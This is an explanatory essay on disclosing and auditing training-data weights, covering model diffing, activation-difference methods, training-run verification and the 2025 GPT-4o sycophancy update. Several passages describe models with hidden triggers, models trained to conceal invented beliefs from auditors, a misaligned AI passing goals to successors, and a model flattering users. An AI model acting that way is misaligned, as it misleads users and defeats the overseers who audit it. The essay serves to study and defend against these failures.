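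Anthropic's scores show that a developer can be open about behaviour and secretive about data. Readers can compare a Claude model's behaviour with the company's constitution, whose current version dates from January 2026 and gives reasons for the values it sets out. But the constitution gives no figures for the training data meant to produce that behaviour, and research papers such as the one by Kutasov and colleagues fill only part of the gap. A statement of intended behaviour also cannot cover unintended effects, such as the goblins.

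When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card or model card that mainly reports tests of the model's abilities and risks. Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally leave out essential information about the model itself. Eight companies listed the safety measures they applied after pretraining, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well those measures worked, and none released what outsiders would need to reproduce the evaluations. A reader might learn that a new model refuses dangerous requests more often, but not whether new documents, reweighting or reinforcement learning caused the change.

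The summaries that companies have posted for California are even more general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and groups the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Readers could not use a summary this general to tell one OpenAI model from another or to tell apart two sets of data weights.

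Ai2, at the other extreme, has released the training data for its Olmo models, with enough detail about repetition and order for outsiders to rebuild part of a run. This openness made much of the research on steering possible. Even with the data published, Goodfire needed a probe and retraining to find out which preference pairs had led OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests.

Few open models come with this much information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can download a model's parameters and test it in detail, but the parameters do not show what data it was trained on.

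### The case for disclosure

A developer can use the same technique to fix a safety problem or to give a model a political or commercial slant. Giving 2 percent of the data five times as much weight might make a model refuse to help build weapons or make it recommend a sponsor's products. Supporters of disclosure argue that users and regulators cannot tell these cases apart if only the developer knows what it changed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* objects to letting companies that build AI systems decide what the public learns about them.

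In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the Center for AI and Digital Policy says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but argues that outsiders cannot confirm the removal without data transparency. California's law helps only a little, because a developer would have to disclose that it had filtered the data and why, but not what the filter removed or how well it worked.

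For a known concern, testing the finished model gives better evidence than a list of weights, because it measures the behaviour directly. Anyone can ask assistant B about rent control a thousand times and count the answers on each side. But testers have to know what to ask. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on poisonous fish recipes, and the model seemed normal until someone mentioned a fishing trip. Testers with a record of the recipes and their weight would have known what to ask about.

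A record could also give false reassurance. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model only on coding problems, it still leaned politically liberal, so a developer could truthfully report using no political data and still release a slanted model. A record also wouldn't settle what counts as a slant. The company behind assistant B might describe its goal as economic accuracy, and a tenants' group would disagree, but disclosure would at least let them argue about the same facts.

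### Objections to disclosure

One objection to a law requiring developers to report all reweighting is that every mixture of data is already a set of weights. Wu lists the proportions of different domains and the order of the data among the choices that strongly affect a model's performance. There is no neutral setting to compare against, since giving every document a weight of 1 favours whatever is most common on the web. The law would therefore cover nearly every decision about data, and readers of the reports might struggle to find the few that mattered.

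This is a good argument against a rule that covers all weights equally. A narrower rule could apply when a developer chooses weights to change a disposition, but it would miss accidental changes, such as the effect of OLMo 2's preference data on refusals. To cover both cases, the rule could also require a report whenever a developer's own tests show a substantial change in a listed behaviour, whatever the cause.

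Companies also object that data choices are trade secrets. In its lawsuit, xAI calls the California law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and claims protection for both its datasets and the way it uses them. The company argues that even a partial list of sources could help rivals decide what to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The district court found xAI's property claim too abstract at that stage, as PPC Land reports in *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

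California's reply would be weaker if developers had to publish exact weights, because those are specific facts that a rival could copy. But copied weights may mainly help companies that use a similar model, since the reward-model weights computed on Gemma 2 did little for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer would reveal much less with a broad statement, such as saying that it had doubled the share of refusals in its SFT data without naming any examples.

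Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation in companies' scores to the companies' own choices. IBM earned every available point for disclosing its data, computing and training methods, which suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses and reported a total cost of about $10 million for its model. Companies that spend far more to compete for the most capable model may lose more by disclosing as much.

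Another objection to publishing data weights is that readers may learn little from them about a model's behaviour. In much of the research on reweighting, an expert who saw only the weights could not have predicted the results. If so, however, publishing the weights alone would also reveal few secrets about how to shape a model's behaviour. The objection is a better reason to add the random control and the measured side effects than to withhold the whole record.

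### Confidential disclosure to an auditor

A developer could publish a short statement and give the full record to an independent auditor. The statement would name the targeted behaviour, the approximate share of the data involved and the side effects measured. The auditor would receive the exact weights, the examples and the test results, and would report whether the statement was accurate. For assistant B, the public would learn that the company had targeted opinions on rent control, but rivals would not learn which answers it had used.

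Parts of this arrangement already exist. The EU code gives the AI Office confidential access to documentation on request, but doesn't require a random control or routine inspection. IBM also earned the index's point for giving an outside party direct access to its training data.

An auditor who can read the training data may still be unable to tell how it affected the model. Finding out takes retraining, which would be very expensive for a leading model. The auditor could instead check the developer's own controls, or repeat the reweighting on a smaller model from the same family.

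An independent auditor would be hardest to find when the concern is political. A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, while a government auditor may share the slant it is supposed to detect or may have asked for it. If the developer published the behaviour it was targeting, outsiders could test for it themselves, which would limit this risk. The auditor would also have to confirm that the record describes the training run that produced the released model, which is a separate technical problem.

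## Detecting a reweighting that was not disclosed

Suppose the company behind assistant B keeps its data weights secret. It gives an auditor the million conversations used for both assistants, and the auditor reads them all. Tenants wrote 20,000 of the answers and landlords wrote another 20,000, and both sets look reasonable. The auditor can't tell from the text that a landlord's answer counted 25 times as much as a tenant's. The company's intent shows only in the data weights, so an auditor who reviewed just the conversations would approve both assistants.

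This risk is greatest when the developer multiplies the loss. Repeating examples instead leaves copies that an auditor can count, as long as the auditor sees the data in the form the model trained on.

### Error, undeclared choice and tampering

A harmful weighting can be an honest mistake. Ai2 didn't intend OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests, nor did OpenAI intend its models to mention goblins more often. In such cases the developer's records are accurate and it has good reason to help find the cause. A company may also choose a slant and not disclose it. Its internal records may still be accurate, but outsiders need the power to demand them. A third possibility is tampering, where someone changes the training without permission and the records may be false.

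In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) analyse tampering as a threat to US national security. They consider foreign states the most likely attackers and rate employees as a moderate risk. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and influence internal reviews, so an executive's secret change would fall somewhere between company policy and tampering. Banerjee and Aarne also consider that a misaligned AI system helping to build its successor might try to pass on its own goals, although they judge that current models probably lack the necessary abilities.

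Their report concentrates on malicious training text, but many of the defences it recommends could also protect a company's file of data weights. These include requiring several people to approve any change to a dataset, storing data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and logging every filter and transformation.

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the developer hands over. The table applies this to assistant B.

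| What the auditor has | What the auditor could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from both assistants | B argues against rent control more often | Whether data weights are the cause |
| The parameters of B and its base model | Which topics and words fine-tuning made more likely | Whether the weights or the examples had this effect |
| The conversations without their weights | Each group wrote 20,000 answers | The 25-fold difference in weight |
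| The conversations and the declared weights | The 25-fold difference, if the company is honest | Whether the company really used these weights |
| All of the above, with training code and checkpoints | Whether the declared weights produced the model | Why the company chose them |

### Testing the released model

An auditor who already suspects a slant can easily test for it. If model A argues against rent control in 50 percent of its answers and model B does so in 60 percent, with 1,000 answers from each, the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. Banerjee and Aarne regard consistent political bias as the least worrying kind of tampering because repeated questions can expose it, though they accept that people disagree about what counts as neutral.

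An auditor who has no specific change in mind can search for differences between two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to each of two models. A language model described how each pair of responses differed, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into hypotheses and checked them on 500 new prompts. They also tried passing both sets of responses through a third model and comparing which of that model's internal features each set activated.

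Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9 percent of responses, up from 0.7 percent, and mathematical notation in 11.1 percent, up from 5.2 percent. Both methods also detected harmful advice from a model fine-tuned on risky financial tips, although the behaviour appeared on only 3.4 percent of the new prompts.

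Neither method revealed that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Few of the prompts were relevant to this assumption, and the model showed it inconsistently even on those. The same could happen with assistant B. If one conversation in 10,000 concerns rent control, a random set of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of containing none.

Comparing versions also requires access to both. For some of the changes it tracked, *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that providers gave notice only in changelogs or on deprecation pages, not in the model's responses. In October 2026, for example, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that eight of nine providers publish release notes, but only two explicitly flag changes relevant to safety. DeepSeek kept the same model name through ten documented releases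 over 19 months. Auditors therefore need to save a model's answers before the provider replaces the model.

Researchers can also estimate a model's training mix from the text it generates, but only roughly. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes an experiment on two models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on a known mix of sources such as books, computer code and Wikipedia. The researchers had each model generate 2,048 random passages and sorted them by likely source. For most sources, the share of passages was close to the source's true share of the training data.

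*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) instead uses a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The order in which the tokenizer learned to merge letters reflects how common those combinations were in its own training text. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes the results as coarse because they cover whole languages, domains or sources. Developers normally build the tokenizer before they train the model, so it would not reflect data weights set during fine-tuning. Neither method could separate two groups of chat answers on the same subject.

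### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer with full access can also miss a change in its own model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

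OpenAI attributes the shift mainly to reward signals, not data weights. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Upweighting part of the training data could weaken a safeguard in the same way.

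The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive results over the testers' doubts.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, so the company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a release.

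The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that it included too little in its release notes. Users noticed quickly because the flattery affected everyday conversations. A change limited to an uncommon subject could go unnoticed for much longer, especially if the developer had no test for it.

### Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint

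An auditor who can download a model's parameters can look for changes that its answers don't reveal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

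The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. For each of the first five token positions j, they computed the average difference in activations at a middle layer,

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning),

where hⱼ is the list of activations at that position. They then translated δⱼ into words that the model associates with it. They also added a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote, which made its text resemble the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "Culinary" and the text turned into recipes.

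The usefulness of these clues was tested by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asking it to work out what each model had learned. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
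| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The clues helped the agents far more than extra conversation with the model did. But each of these models had trained on a single narrow subject, and mixing in even one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. When half the documents were unrelated, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2. In some cases the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none.

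A reweighted dataset would probably be even harder to detect. The landlords' answers make up 9.4 percent of the training weight in assistant B, well below the one-half share at which detection had already become difficult. The experiments used different data and a different kind of training, so the comparison is only rough.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with mixed data by comparing the models' predictions instead of their activations. At each position in a text, a model gives every possible next token a score. Using a set of ordinary texts, the researchers subtracted the original model's scores from the fine-tuned model's at each position and listed the tokens whose scores had risen most. They then counted how often each token was listed. This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated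 text to one part fine-tuning data.

Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder case, based on an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model in that game had learned 52 invented beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes that contain chocolate, and had then been trained to hide them. Some of the teams investigating it failed, even after tens of hours of work. On a public copy of the model, Kocher and colleagues found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". But they already knew the 52 beliefs. An auditor who didn't know them and saw "chocolate" on the list would know to ask about recipes, but would still have to find out what the model did with them.

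Other methods examine the parameters directly. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyses how fine-tuning changed them, without needing the training data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on parameters, activations and predictions. It tested them on models with planted hidden behaviours, used clean models as controls, and found that no single method was enough.

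To detect reweighting, an auditor also needs a suitable model for comparison. Comparing assistant B with its base model would reveal everything it learned in fine-tuning, including arguments on both sides of rent control that assistant A also learned. To isolate the effect of the weights, the auditor would need a model trained on the same conversations with every weight at 1. The company could easily provide one, but an outsider would need the data and enough computing power to train it.

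### Inspecting the data and the weights

Banerjee and Aarne argue that it is usually better to audit a model together with its training data. In the auditing game, the teams could have learned what to test from any training text that described the 52 beliefs. Assistant B's conversations contain no such text, so its auditor would need the weights as well.

A weight of 5 on one group's answers is easy to spot, but a different weight on every example, as in the reward-model study by Wang and colleagues, is harder to interpret. Those weights varied so widely that an auditor could learn little from any single one. Averages over groups of similar examples can be more informative. The 3,466 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal had an average weight of 0.51, against 0.97 overall. For a random group of that size, the average would have a standard error of about 0.01, so the gap is far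 too large to be due to chance. Even a sample of 100 such pairs would be enough to show it.

An auditor could sort examples by topic, source and type of response, and look for groups with unusual average weights. This works only if the sorting happens to separate the reweighted examples from the rest. Data checks can also miss signals that are spread across many ordinary-looking examples.

An auditor can't infer a motive from an unusual average either. The researchers only wanted to reduce a bias towards long answers, but an auditor who saw the low weights on those 3,466 pairs might suspect that someone wanted the model to favour needless refusals. Logs of who set the weights, when and for what stated purpose would help an auditor distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice.

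Only retraining would show what the weights did to the model's behaviour, so a developer might offer attribution scores as evidence that takes less compute to produce. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports a desired claim, even if other methods had given negative results. The 12 methods they compared often disagreed, which would make this easy. If each of 12 independent methods had a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dataset, the chance that at least one would do so would be 46 percent. Related methods make similar errors, so the real figure would be lower, but the auditor should still choose the method before seeing any results or require results from several families of methods.

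### Rerunning part of the training

All of this assumes that the developer has handed over the real data and weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this. The developer gives a trusted auditor a transcript of the training run, which includes the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor tests whether the training it describes could have produced the final model.

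One test relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

If the transcript is accurate, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. The auditor can test this on a small sample of documents. In experiments with GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, the test could distinguish a complete segment of training from one in which the developer had secretly left out 5 percent of the data. Checking 1 percent of the documents in every segment would take about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training.

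In a stronger test, the auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the declared training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Small differences between chips prevent an exact match even when the declaration is true, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance. Repeating the whole run this way would take too much computation, but the test caught undeclared additions that the first test missed. In one case the researchers had added computer code equal to 5 percent of the data in a segment, and in another they had added 50 percent more web text.

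The developer must also derive the order of the data from a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the dataset. This makes it very hard to invent a different dataset later that would produce the same model. The developer could include the data weights in the hash, so that those could not be changed later either.

Choi and colleagues' published experiments cover added and missing data but not changed weights, so the predictions here are inferred from their method. The memory test should catch weights of 0 if enough examples are affected, but the 2.5 percent that Luo and colleagues deleted is below the smallest amount tested. An example with a weight of 5 would still show a jump in M, probably a larger one than usual, so a test that only checks whether the model trained on the example would miss the extra weight.

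Rerunning a segment should be more sensitive. If the company declared that every weight in assistant B was 1, the auditor's rerun would apply different updates from the original. With 4 percent of the examples reweighted and batches of 128 in random order, more than 99 percent of batches would contain at least one reweighted example. The extra weight on the landlords' answers is equivalent to 8 percent more data, slightly more than the 5 percent of computer code that the test detected. But those answers resemble other chats much more than code resembles web text, so the difference between the rerun and the original could fall within the tolerance. An experiment with known weights could show whether the test would detect it.

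Later proposals develop the same idea. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to a series of checkpoints and the auditor can replay the updates between them. More frequent checkpoints allow finer checks but require more evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing the reruns in a data centre that both sides trust, to protect trade secrets, and estimates that this would become practical in one to five years. Banerjee and Aarne add that the company should regularly check that the model it serves is identical to the one it approved. Otherwise, an auditor could verify one model while the public used another.

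A successful rerun would show that the declared weights produced the model, but those weights might still be slanted. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can miss small changes. Their method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data is unknown in advance, so it could not have verified the stage in which GPT-4o learned from users' ratings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that reruns are of limited use when the developer fixes the order of the data in advance, as in a curriculum. Such a curriculum could add certain documents late in training.
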